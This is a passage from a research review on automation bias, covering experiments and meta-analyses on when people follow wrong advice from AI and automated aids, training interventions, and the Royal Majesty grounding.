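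A higher switch rate does not necessarily show overreliance, because it includes changes from wrong answers to right ones. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, where guessing would give 2.5, and a person who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from a well-tested system. Participants seem to have followed this logic to some extent. Those who got every practice round wrong changed more than 25 per cent of their answers after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect practice score.

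Horowitz and Kahn also report better evidence that knowledge helps. Among respondents who had done badly during practice, they examined cases in which people changed their answer on the AI's advice, either correcting an error or abandoning a right answer. For those with little AI background, about half of these changes were corrections, as would be expected if they had guessed at the aircraft and accepted advice at random. For those with the most background, nearly 70 per cent were corrections.

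### West Point cadets and the public

Soldiers may have to act on an AI's identification of a target, and their training could make them either more deferential or more careful. For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn and colleagues ran the aircraft experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. They analyzed errors only in the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

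The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of the rounds counted (20 of 516), and the public did so in 9.0 per cent (143 of 1,592). These percentages understate how often wrong advice misled people, because the totals seem to include rounds in which the advice was right. The total for the public is almost exactly the 1,580 or so rounds expected if all rounds with advice were counted (702 people with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in about 45 per cent of them), although Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. When the researchers modelled only the rounds with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for the public (15.0 to 21.3).

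The totals also affect the paper's other main result, that cadets and the public rejected correct advice about equally often (44.4 and 45.1 per cent). If the totals include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant, someone who identified the aircraft correctly and kept that answer would count as rejecting the AI's advice. The similar percentages therefore don't show that cadets were as reluctant as the public to accept a useful correction.

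The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, about the same as guessing. A cadet who could recognise the aircraft had less reason to defer to anyone. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but a score out of five is a rough measure of skill, so the adjustment is probably incomplete.

Knowledge of AI does not obviously explain the gap. Cadets scored higher than the public on the AI index (0.41 against 0.25), but in the model this score did not predict who followed wrong advice. The groups also differed in many other ways. The public took part in 2022, before chatbots became widely used, and lived in nine countries. The cadets all attended a selective American academy, and 72 per cent were men. Military education may have made them more careful, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but this comparison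 cannot separate its effect from those of the other differences.

The cadets paid more attention than the public to how the adviser was described. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when it was described as "extensively" tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in training, whereas the public switched about equally often in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). The description did not affect whether the advice was right in the experiment, but in most real settings a tested system would deserve more trust.

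### Time pressure

A short deadline leaves less time to check an aid, so people would be expected to check less. Rosbach and colleagues tested this in their pathology experiment by giving the experts a ten-second countdown for half of the 20 images. They counted an estimate of the percentage of tumour cells as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, the minimum for a common form of DNA test.

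Wrong AI advice overturned a correct assessment equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 cases (about 7 per cent) each. However, the resulting errors were larger under the time pressure of the countdown, with final estimates an average of 27.8 percentage points from the true value, compared with 19.4 points without it.

Both results are uncertain. With so few overturned cases, the experiment could easily have missed a rise from 7 to 10 per cent. The difference in severity comes from comparing two groups of 19 errors, which varied widely within each group. Rosbach and colleagues did not test this difference for statistical significance, and chance could produce a difference of eight points.

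There was stronger evidence that time pressure increased reliance in general. On a scale from 0 to 1, average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. This may have been sensible, because people whose own judgment has become less accurate should give more weight to an adviser whose accuracy has not changed. The countdown raised the experts' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points when they worked alone, but only from 11.7 to 12.2 when they had the AI.

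The AI brought experts' estimates closer to the truth on average, but it was less helpful for decisions at the 25 per cent threshold. Across both conditions, it led experts to correct 29 wrong assessments and abandon 38 right ones. This can happen because a small change in an estimate near the threshold can reverse the decision, and even a large improvement may not affect the decision if the estimate is far from the threshold.

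Other studies have found conflicting effects of time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Stephen Rice and others in which people relied more on automation under time pressure, and a 2022 study by Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey in which they relied less. Rieger and Manzey's participants searched X-ray images of luggage, and the difference in tasks may matter. Reading advice and deciding whether to believe it takes time, so a person with only a few seconds may ignore the aid and look at the image. The pathologists in Rosbach's study could quickly read a single percentage and move their estimate partway towards it with little thought.

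The aircraft experiment gives some evidence that pressure increases reliance. In the harder rounds, participants had seven seconds instead of ten, and one feature of the aircraft was hidden. They changed their answers about four percentage points more often than in the easier rounds, whether the adviser was an AI or a person. But the hidden feature alone could explain this, since it made their own first answers less reliable. The order of the rounds may also have contributed, since the harder ones always came last.

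All of these experiments used a countdown for each decision. A pathologist at work more often has a long list of cases to finish by the end of the day, and can choose which to rush. Someone who saves time on easy cases and spends it on difficult ones might make fewer errors than the experiments suggest, but this depends on recognising which cases are difficult.

### Workload

Workload includes both the time pressure on a decision and the other tasks that compete for attention. The best-known evidence that it matters is the 1993 monitoring experiment, in which participants missed most failures when they had three tasks but almost none when they only had to watch the gauges. Researchers therefore came to see complacency as a problem of having too much to do.

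A heavier workload may not make people more likely to over-rely on advice. In David Lyell's prescribing experiment, longer drug lists did not lead medical students to make more errors after bad alerts. In 2018, he and his colleagues analyzed the students' reports of cognitive load, or how hard they had to think. Students who missed dangerous drugs that the program had failed to flag reported a lower load than students who caught them.

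The low load among the students who made errors is the opposite of what we would expect if overload had caused those errors. Lyell and his colleagues suggested that these students had put too little effort into the task. Relying on the program could also have lowered the load, because prescribing is easier for a student who doesn't look up each drug.

People can therefore show automation bias without being overloaded. The radiologists who accepted wrong mammogram ratings and the people who accepted a chatbot's wrong answers about films also had only one task. Rosbach and colleagues note that how hard an aid's output is to verify may matter in such settings. Someone with nothing else to do can easily read a gauge, but extra time does not make it obvious whether software has read an X-ray image correctly.

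Competing tasks can increase overreliance. Removing a control-room operator's other duties may prevent many missed failures, but the same change might do little for a doctor who accepts a decision aid's plausible diagnosis because checking it would mean working through the whole case again.

### Accountability

Psychologists had found that people think more carefully when they expect to justify their decisions to someone else. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues applied this idea in their 1998 study of 25 airline pilots by telling some that they would have to answer for their performance. The instruction made no significant difference, but the pilots who said afterwards that they had felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

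The manipulation most likely failed because airline pilots already feel accountable. They are responsible for their passengers and their employers test them regularly, so an instruction from a researcher adds little. The experiment was also too small to detect a modest effect. Regardless of group, pilots differed in how responsible they felt for managing the automation, and those differences could be related to their errors even though the instruction was not.

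The relationship does not show that feeling accountable made the pilots check. Conscientious pilots may both feel responsible and check the instruments out of habit, in which case making other pilots feel more responsible would not make them check more. The pilots also described their feelings after the flight. Those who remembered checking carefully may have concluded that they had taken responsibility, while those who knew they had missed something may have preferred to put some of the blame on the machine.

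An experiment that assigns accountability at random avoids both problems if the assignment changes how accountable people feel. In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported such an experiment with 181 students, who had no prior professional responsibility for the outcome. They held some students accountable for their overall performance and others for the accuracy of their responses, their speed or how well they tracked a target. Students accountable for accuracy or overall performance made fewer omission and commission errors than students who were not accountable, but those accountable for speed or tracking did not.

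Accountability therefore reduced errors only when it covered the decisions in which the aid could mislead people. Having to justify fast responses gave students no more reason to look at the gauges, and having to justify good tracking gave them a reason to look away. This also suggests that being watched doesn't make people more careful at everything.

There has been little research since on how accountability affects work with automation, as Wilkins notes in a student thesis at Arizona State University. It is unclear how long the benefit lasts once people have answered for their decisions many times without trouble. The 2000 experiment suggests that employers should avoid holding people accountable only for speed, because doing so made no difference to students' errors. A hospital would be doing this if it recorded how quickly its doctors report scans but not how often they repeat the software's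 mistakes.

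## Whether training and experience help, and how long effects last

Employers can also try to reduce overreliance through training. They can give people more practice with the aid, tell them to check its output, teach them about automation bias, or show them some of its failures before they depend on it. Researchers have tested all four methods, with quite different results.

### More practice

Singh, Singh and Saha (2007), in *Monitoring Performance and Mental Workload in an Automated System*, compared two lengths of practice in 80 people who were not pilots. The participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine, as in the 1993 monitoring experiment. Half had practised with the automation for 30 minutes and half for 60. During the hour-long test, the 30-minute group detected 49.1 per cent of the automated system's failures and the 60-minute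 group detected 50.8 per cent.

The published statistics imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 8 percentage points worse to 11 points better, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Whether the monitor's reliability varied mattered more. Participants detected 59 per cent of failures when it varied and 41 per cent when it was constant.

Longer practice made people respond faster and manage the fuel better, but they did not catch noticeably more of the monitor's failures, perhaps because they also learned during the extra half-hour that the automation usually works. The instructions may also have limited the benefit, since the researchers told participants to attend only to tracking and fuel even though they also had to catch the monitor's failures.

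An earlier study by Sharma and Singh, cited in the paper, found that practice at doing the tasks by hand did not help either. Parasuraman and Manzey likewise concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that simple practice does not overcome complacency. These results don't contradict the finding that very experienced radiologists resist wrong suggestions better than beginners, because years of reading scans teach a person to judge them, while an hour with an engine monitor mostly teaches a routine.

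### Instructions to verify and lessons about the bias

In a second experiment for NASA, Skitka compared three ways of instructing people. The 144 students formed 48 one-person crews and 48 two-person crews. They flew four simulated flights with the same monitoring aid as in her first experiment. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

Some crews were told that they could check the aid against the gauges and map, and others that they must. The rest were told that they must check and were also given a short lesson on omission errors, commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of all crews also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid.

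Crews who knew only that they could check followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions. Those who knew they had to check followed 3.31, and those who had the lesson followed 2.59. The "Verify" prompt made no difference. It appeared beside both right and wrong instructions, so it didn't help students tell when to be suspicious.

Skitka reports that the lesson worked significantly better than either of the other forms of training. Crews given the lesson made an average of 1.25 fewer errors than crews given ordinary training, and 0.72 fewer than crews given only the instruction to verify. If each form of training had 32 crews, the published averages and standard deviations give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.4 to 2.1 for the first difference and about –0.2 to 1.7 for the second, which includes zero. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the lesson and the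 instruction together reduce errors, but weaker evidence that the lesson improves on the instruction alone.

None of the training reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. The journal article on the experiment, by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, also reports that training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. The abstract of a related conference paper instead reports that training reduced omission errors. The NASA report is the better source because it sets out its analysis, which found no reduction in omission errors.

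One explanation for the difference is that students who have learned to compare every message with the gauges can check a wrong instruction when it appears. When the aid fails to announce an event, there is no message to prompt a check, so they have to keep looking at the gauges while also tracking the target. A lesson can make students more suspicious of messages without giving them more attention for this monitoring.

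Parasuraman and Manzey were more pessimistic, writing in their review that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Skitka's results support this if prevention means eliminating the errors, because students who had the lesson still followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions. But they followed about a third fewer than students with ordinary training, and an employer might well think that worth a few minutes of instruction.

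Few studies have tested longer courses on AI in this way. In the trial of physicians with 20 hours of AI training, wrong advice still misled them, but there was no untrained group for comparison.

### A second crew member

In Skitka's experiment, two-person crews did no better than students working alone on either kind of error. The crews missed about 31 per cent of the unannounced events, or 1.85 out of six. If two people watching the same gauges each missed 31 per cent, and their lapses were unrelated, both would miss the same event only about 10 per cent of the time, so a pair would miss about 0.6 of the six events.

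The co-pilots' other work may explain part of this. The pilot tracked the target and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped to monitor and also worked through 75 multiplication problems. Because both were responsible for monitoring, each could have left it to the other. They also used the same aid. If one of them took its silence to mean that nothing was wrong, the other probably did too, so their lapses would not have been independent.

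These were pairs of students with no experience as a crew, whereas airline pilots learn to divide up their monitoring and challenge each other. A parallel NASA study with pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews, but it included no pilots flying alone, so it cannot show whether the second pilot reduced errors.

### Letting trainees experience failures

Elin Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tried a different approach, letting trainees find out for themselves that an aid can be wrong. Their participants supervised the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. When something broke, an aid raised an alarm and offered a diagnosis. Participants could test the diagnosis by clicking to open tank levels, flow rates and graphs. The computer recorded every click, so the researchers could measure directly how much they checked.

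In one study, all trainees heard that a diagnostic aid might fail, but only some received false diagnoses during training. Those trainees later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than the others, but they did not look at the system more often while the aid was silent. In the test, participants who followed a false diagnosis had generally checked less than those who rejected it. The researchers concluded that exposure to failures reduces the risk but may not remove it.

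Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey ran a companion experiment, reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. This time the aid's diagnoses were always right during training, but for half of the students it raised no alarm for two of the ten faults. After each 20-minute unit, the experimenter reviewed the students' records with them to make sure they knew about the missed faults. All 23 students whose results counted then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. The aid handled the first nine faults correctly but did not report the tenth.

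Of the students who had only heard that failures were possible, 80 per cent missed the tenth fault, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. Each group had only about ten people, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. When the aid missed another fault later in the session, the rates were 22 and 18 per cent respectively.

The students who had only been warned therefore caught up after one real failure. The training let the other students experience that first failure when it could do no damage. In a hospital or a control room, the first failure people learn from may hurt someone.

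The aid gave a false diagnosis for the last fault, and 74 per cent of the students accepted it, with little difference between the two groups. By then the aid had missed at least two faults for every student, but their doubts about its alarms had apparently not spread to its diagnoses. Together, the two experiments suggest that people learn to distrust the particular function that failed. A hospital that trains doctors with examples of false alerts should not expect them to get better at noticing when an alert is missing.

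In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey studied how long the effect of a failure lasts. Their 88 engineering students used a later version of the spacecraft simulation, and half of them received a false diagnosis at the start of the session. The aid then gave either five correct diagnoses over half an hour or 20 over two hours before the false diagnosis the researchers were interested in.

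| Students who accepted the final false diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Of the students who had experienced an earlier failure, 4.5 per cent accepted the final false diagnosis, compared with 20.4 per cent of the others. The number of correct diagnoses between the earlier failure and the final one made no significant difference, but with only 11 errors in total, the experiment was unlikely to detect a gradual loss of caution.

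In the groups that worked for two hours, students who had seen the aid fail early opened 97.4 per cent of the readings they needed to test its correct diagnoses, and the others opened 92.0 per cent. The gap lasted the whole session, even though their trust in the aid slowly recovered. Checking did not decline significantly in either group, but two hours may be too short to test Parasuraman and Manzey's feedback loop.

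The extra checks added no measurable time, because each needed only a few clicks. Distrust would slow people down more where a check takes ten minutes, and a single memorable failure there could lead them to rely on the aid too little.

More checking would not have prevented every error. Of the 11 students who accepted the false diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed. The researchers stopped the simulation when the students accepted the diagnosis and asked what the readings had shown. Four of the five seemed not to have properly taken in what they saw. This suggests that most of these five students had not knowingly overruled the evidence, which click records alone could not show. Training that rewards people for carrying out checks may therefore not prevent such errors, since these four had carried them out.

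About 20 per cent of the students without an earlier failure accepted a false diagnosis in this experiment, compared with 74 per cent of all students in the previous one. The reason for the difference is unclear. Students in the previous experiment had opened only about 60 per cent of the relevant readings. Reichenbach and colleagues admitted only people who had passed a test of finding faults without the aid. Perhaps being able to diagnose a fault makes checking easier and more worthwhile, or perhaps the test screened out careless participants. An experiment that randomly assigned practice at finding faults without the aid could distinguish between these explanations.

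### Weeks and months later

None of these training experiments reports a test days or weeks after the training. Skitka's students flew right after their instruction, and the longest interval between a failure and the final test in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment was about two hours. The interval could be far longer at work. If an aid errs once in 1,000 cases and a doctor sees 20 cases a day, the next error will come on average after 50 working days. An employer who relied on a single training session would be assuming that its effect lasts ten weeks, which nobody has shown.

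An aid can also affect people's decisions after they stop using it. In 2023 Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute reported that people who had worked with a biased AI on a simulated medical task went on making the same kind of error without it. Since they no longer had the AI to defer to, they had apparently learned its mistake as though it were a fact about the task. Withdrawing a faulty aid may therefore not stop the errors if nobody tells its users which of its answers were wrong.

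People can also lose a skill, or the habit of using it, while an aid does part of the work. The most discussed evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks possible growths on the screen. Sánchez reports that doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent of those they did without AI after it had become routine.

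The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors to use AI or go without it, so something else may have changed between them. The patients may have been younger or healthier in the second period, or the doctors busier. If doctors tended to use the AI for patients who seemed likely to have adenomas, the patients examined without it would have had fewer adenomas to find. Sánchez treats the result as a reason for further research, and his review concludes that the evidence does not establish how large such effects are or how long they last.

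Even if AI did cause the whole decline, clinics might still find more adenomas by using it. Sánchez describes two randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate, from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent in one and from 20.3 to 29.1 per cent in the other. If a clinic's detection rate rose by 9 percentage points when it used AI and fell by 6 when it did not, its overall rate would be higher than before it adopted AI as long as it used AI in more than 40 per cent of its colonoscopies. Patients would be worse off if their doctor had come to depend on AI and had to work without it.

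How much this matters depends on why detection fell. Doctors used to a program that points out growths may search the screen less actively, and could perhaps recover the habit within days of losing the program. If they have become worse at recognising small adenomas, they would probably need retraining. Comparing one period before AI was introduced with one period after cannot distinguish these possibilities. Researchers would have to assign some doctors to regular sessions without AI and follow all the doctors for months to see whether those sessions preserved detection rates.

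## How large the effect is across pooled studies

Single experiments give very different estimates of how often people follow wrong advice. In one, pathology experts abandoned about 7 per cent of their correct assessments after wrong AI advice, while in another, every airline pilot who saw a false fire warning shut down the engine. A meta-analysis should give a steadier estimate because it combines the results of several studies, but those studies must have measured the same thing, and few studies of automation bias did.

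### Four studies and a ratio of 1.26

In *Automation bias* (2011), Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed research from several fields, focusing on health care. Goddard's doctoral thesis sets out the pooled calculation. She screened 13,821 papers and kept 74 studies, but pooled only four, which had high quality scores and similar methods. In three, led by Hillson, Tsai and Southern, doctors read electrocardiograms with or without an incorrect computer interpretation. In the fourth, led by Sowan, nurses looked for errors in drug infusions using computer-generated or handwritten orders.

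| Study | Wrong decisions with the computer's output | Wrong decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hillson, 1995 | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) |
| Tsai, 2003 | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) |
| Sowan, 2006 | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) |
| Southern, 2009 | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) |
| All four | 231 of 427 (54%) | 172 of 407 (42%) |

Across the pooled studies, people were 26 per cent more likely to decide wrongly when an aid gave wrong advice than when they judged the same cases without an aid (risk ratio 1.26, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). If people alone would get 42 of 100 such cases wrong, wrong advice raises the number to about 53 (47 to 61). The 11 extra errors are per 100 cases in which the aid is wrong, not per 100 cases overall. The 26 per cent is the relative increase in errors, not the share of wrong advice that people follow.

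The ratio is a poor guide for tasks that people seldom get wrong unaided. If they make five errors in 100 cases without the aid, the ratio predicts only about six when the aid's advice is wrong. Yet in the prescribing experiment, false alerts raised the share of students who withheld a safe drug from 7.4 to 64.3 per cent, a ratio of nearly nine. In Hillson's study, people without the aid were already wrong 70 per cent of the time, so the ratio could not have exceeded 1.43.

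Sowan's study does not fit the comparison well, because a handwritten order is not the same as having no aid. Leaving it out hardly changes the result, as the published weights then give a ratio of about 1.25. The confidence interval may be too narrow because it treats every decision as independent, while Tsai's 360 readings came from only 30 physicians. Goddard finished her search in January 2010, so the estimate does not directly measure the effect of current AI.

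### What later reviews found

In their review *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) found automation bias in people who had a single task, typically a diagnosis, when the aid's output was complicated to check. Reading an electrocardiogram is one such task. By contrast, when Goddard did her review, many researchers thought that automation bias and complacency arose mainly when people had several tasks at once.

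Lyell and Coiera linked the bias to cognitive load, but the students' reports in the prescribing experiment suggested the opposite. The review is also better evidence of where the bias occurs than of how large it is, because few of the studies reported whether the effect was statistically significant compared with a control condition.

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies published between 2015 and 2025, with 19,774 participants. They did not pool the results. Most of the studies counted how often people agreed with wrong AI recommendations, but others measured how often people switched answers or the weight they gave to advice, and these measures cannot be meaningfully averaged.

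Three of the 35 studies found no general automation bias. In one, participants used an algorithm's scores to help decide whether to end teachers' contracts. They were more inclined to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than a Dutch one. Participants therefore followed the advice selectively, when it matched a stereotype, and an average acceptance rate would have hidden this.

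Romeo and Conti included only studies that focused on automation bias or overreliance, which leaves out experiments where people could have over-relied on an aid but nobody checked. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, searched more broadly and found 45 relevant studies among 5,850 articles. Of these, 32 did not analyse right and wrong advice separately, so they cannot show what happened when the AI was wrong. Jackson and colleagues cite nine of the other 13 as finding that wrong advice reduced diagnostic performance.

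*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reports that ten of its 57 studies described overreliance or related biases. This count is not an estimate of how common the problem is, because a study can only describe overreliance if its researchers looked for it.

### Harm from wrong advice and the net effect of an aid

The risk ratio of 1.26 measures conditional harm, which is the damage an aid does in the cases where it is wrong. Someone deciding whether to introduce the aid needs its net effect across all cases:

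net effect = reliability × gain when the aid is right − (1 − reliability) × loss when it is wrong.

The two can point in opposite directions, as they did in Skitka's flight simulation. Goddard cites another example, a study by Westbrook in which clinicians answered 29 per cent of questions correctly before using a computer system and 50 per cent afterwards. They changed a right answer to a wrong one in 7 per cent of cases, so they must have changed a wrong answer to a right one in about 28 per cent. The study had no control group, so some of these changes might have happened without the system.

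*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) has the largest recent pool of data that allows the effects of both correct and wrong advice to be calculated. It reanalysed 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people from ten datasets, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting rearrests. The differences it reports imply that correct advice raised accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by about 5.3 points. Because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time, the net effect was a gain of about three points.

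An aid's break-even reliability is the reliability at which its net effect is zero. Calculating it again assumes that people behave the same way whatever the aid's error rate. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-ray images, adds another example to those from earlier experiments.

| Task | Gain when the aid is right (points) | Loss when it is wrong (points) | Break-even reliability |
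|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering from icing in a flight simulator | 12 | 59 | 83% |
| Ten datasets pooled by Berger and colleagues | 5.5 | 5.3 | 49% |
| Noticing dangerous drugs with prescribing alerts | 41 | 29 | 41% |
| Solving puzzles with a chatbot | 25 | 14 | 36% |
| Reading X-ray images | 13.4 | 4.8 | 26% |

Wrong prescribing alerts did far more damage than wrong advice did in Berger's datasets, but the alerts have a lower break-even point because correct alerts prevented so many errors.

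Berger and colleagues also used the data to simulate an arrangement in which a person and the AI judge each case separately and a second person decides if they disagree. Compared with giving people the AI's advice, this arrangement was about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong and about ten points more accurate when it was right. Because the AI was usually right, the arrangement was 4.45 points more accurate overall, though it needed the second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset.

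Accepting wrong advice does not always make people less accurate. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants adopted the AI's suggestion 61 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Their accuracy on those questions was still 5.3 points higher than that of people without help, though the difference could be due to chance. The AI had low confidence on these questions, and people tended to get them wrong by themselves.

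### People with AI compared with either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74 per cent of people without it.

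People working with AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). The loss was 0.27 when people chose between fixed options. When they created something, such as a text or an image, they gained 0.19, but this was not statistically significant.

Much depended on who was better at the task to begin with. When the AI was better, adding a person cost 0.54 compared with the AI alone. When the person was better, the combination beat both by 0.46. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study in which the AI was 73 per cent accurate on two different tasks:

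| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. This fits the finding that experienced radiologists and pathologists resist wrong suggestions better than beginners do.

The shortfall of 0.23 includes the effect of rejecting correct advice as well as the effect of overreliance. In Berger's datasets, the person's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right in about 21 of every 100 cases. People adopted the AI's answer in only 34 per cent of those cases, which left about 14 errors uncorrected. In about 13 of every 100 cases, the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. People switched to the AI's answer in 20 per cent of those, which added fewer than three errors. Underreliance therefore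 reduced accuracy about five times as much as overreliance did. However, most of these people were not professionals, and the rates apply to people who had already formed their own answer.

### Why the estimates differ

The same study can suggest too much or too little reliance on AI, depending on the measure used. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the AI was right in 75 per cent of trials. Participants accepted about 61 per cent of its wrong advice, which suggests serious overreliance. But they also overrode the AI in 30.5 per cent of all trials, and about two-thirds of the advice they overrode was right, which suggests they should have relied on it more.

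Summary statistics cause similar confusion. Among the inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's mammogram experiment, wrong ratings rose from 20.3 per cent with right suggestions to 80.2 per cent with wrong ones. This is a difference of 60 percentage points, a risk ratio of about four and an odds ratio of about 16. Goddard's four studies give a risk ratio of 1.26 but an odds ratio of about 1.6. (The radiologists' baseline was also different, since it was their accuracy with right suggestions and not without an aid.)

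The effect also varies with who takes part. In the X-ray study, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points among all participants but by 9.6 among the students. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study mostly of nurses, found that participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations. It contrasts this with a study of 223 dermatologists, who relied mostly on their own judgment rather than on AI. The dermatologists were classifying images in their own specialty, while the nurses were reading short descriptions of primary care cases, so the difference may be due to the task, the expertise or both.

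Planted errors and simulated aids also contribute to the variation, and Sánchez cites both in warning against applying Dratsch's figures directly to practice. *Uncovering the dynamics of human-AI hybrid performance*, a 2025 review by Göndöcs, Horváth and Dörfler, identifies 24 factors that affect how well people and AI perform together, many of which influence one another. It is therefore unsurprising that Vaccaro and colleagues attributed more than 90 per cent of the variation between their results to real differences between studies rather than chance.

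Selective publication may distort the estimates in both directions. Studies designed to demonstrate automation bias are easier to publish if wrong advice does a lot of damage, while studies of a new aid are easier to publish if average performance improves. Goddard had too few studies to test for this. Vaccaro and colleagues found no evidence of it, and argued that any such bias would favour gains from combining people and AI, but they had found a loss. Their argument supports the shortfall of 0.23, but selective publication could still have inflated the gain of 0.64 over people alone.

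### Which figures a reader can use

As a rough starting point, a decision aid might add 5 to 12 errors per 100 cases in which it gives wrong advice. The lower figure comes from Berger's datasets and the upper one from Goddard's four studies. This range suits people who can judge the case themselves and have time to do so. Where the aid's errors are hard to detect, or its users are inexperienced, it is safer to assume 30 or more, since the prescribing students missed 29 more dangerous drugs per 100 when an alert failed to appear.

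For example, suppose an aid is wrong in 5 per cent of cases. If people make 5 to 12 extra errors per 100 wrong outputs, the aid causes 0.25 to 0.6 extra errors per 100 cases overall. If they make 30, it causes 1.5, and its correct advice would have to raise accuracy in the other cases by about 1.6 percentage points to compensate. These figures hold only if people catch rare errors as often as they caught the frequent ones in experiments, and they may well catch a smaller share.

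There is no comparable range for the share of wrong advice that people accept. The 20 per cent in Berger's datasets counts only cases in which the person had first given the right answer, while the 61 per cent in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* counts every case in which the AI was wrong. Vaccaro's gain of 0.64 supports the general claim that people do better with AI than alone, but the results vary too much to predict the effect of a particular aid. An organisation would learn more by testing its own staff, with and without the aid, on a sample of cases that includes some of the aid's real errors.

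## Accidents attributed to automation bias and complacency

Accident investigators have to work out from the damage what the machine did, what the people could have seen and why they did not act on it, whereas experimenters know when an aid failed because they arranged the failure. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, has named overreliance or complacency in several of its findings, usually alongside faults in design and training.

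### The Royal Majesty, 1995

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traced the error to the GPS antenna cable, which had come loose about an hour after departure. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and heading and does not correct for wind or current. The autopilot treated these estimates as satellite positions and steered by them for about 33 hours.

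The GPS receiver chirped for one second when it lost the signal, then displayed the small letters "SOL" and "DR" for the rest of the voyage. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch sat, and the installer had not connected it to a loud external alarm. The officers relied instead on an autopilot alarm that had sounded during earlier GPS problems. That alarm compared the GPS position with the autopilot's dead reckoning. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same speed and compass readings, the two positions agreed and the alarm did not sound.

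The master required an hourly plot of the ship's position on a paper chart, but the officers took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the plots repeated its error. To get the coordinates, they had to read the screen that displayed the two warnings. They knew what the warning letters meant, but none noticed them until after the grounding. The poor design better explains why the officers missed the initial failure than why they missed the letters at every later reading.

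They also had an independent check in Loran-C, a navigation system that uses radio signals from land. It gave the correct position at the site of the grounding, and investigators found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems at 5 and 6 p.m. on the last day and found them about a mile apart. But the ship was probably more than ten miles off course by then, and the NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking the systems.

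Failing to notice the loss of GPS was an omission error, but the officers also made commission errors later that evening. The chief officer saw a radar target at about the time, bearing and distance at which the electronic map led him to expect the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes, and he understandably mistook it for that buoy. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the right one, but glare from the setting sun prevented him from checking by eye.

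The second officer had much stronger evidence that the map was wrong. Soon after 8.30 p.m., lookouts reported unexpected red lights. He never saw the next buoy, but later told the master that he had, partly because the GPS showed the ship on track. A lookout then reported blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the lookouts' reports but did not act on them.

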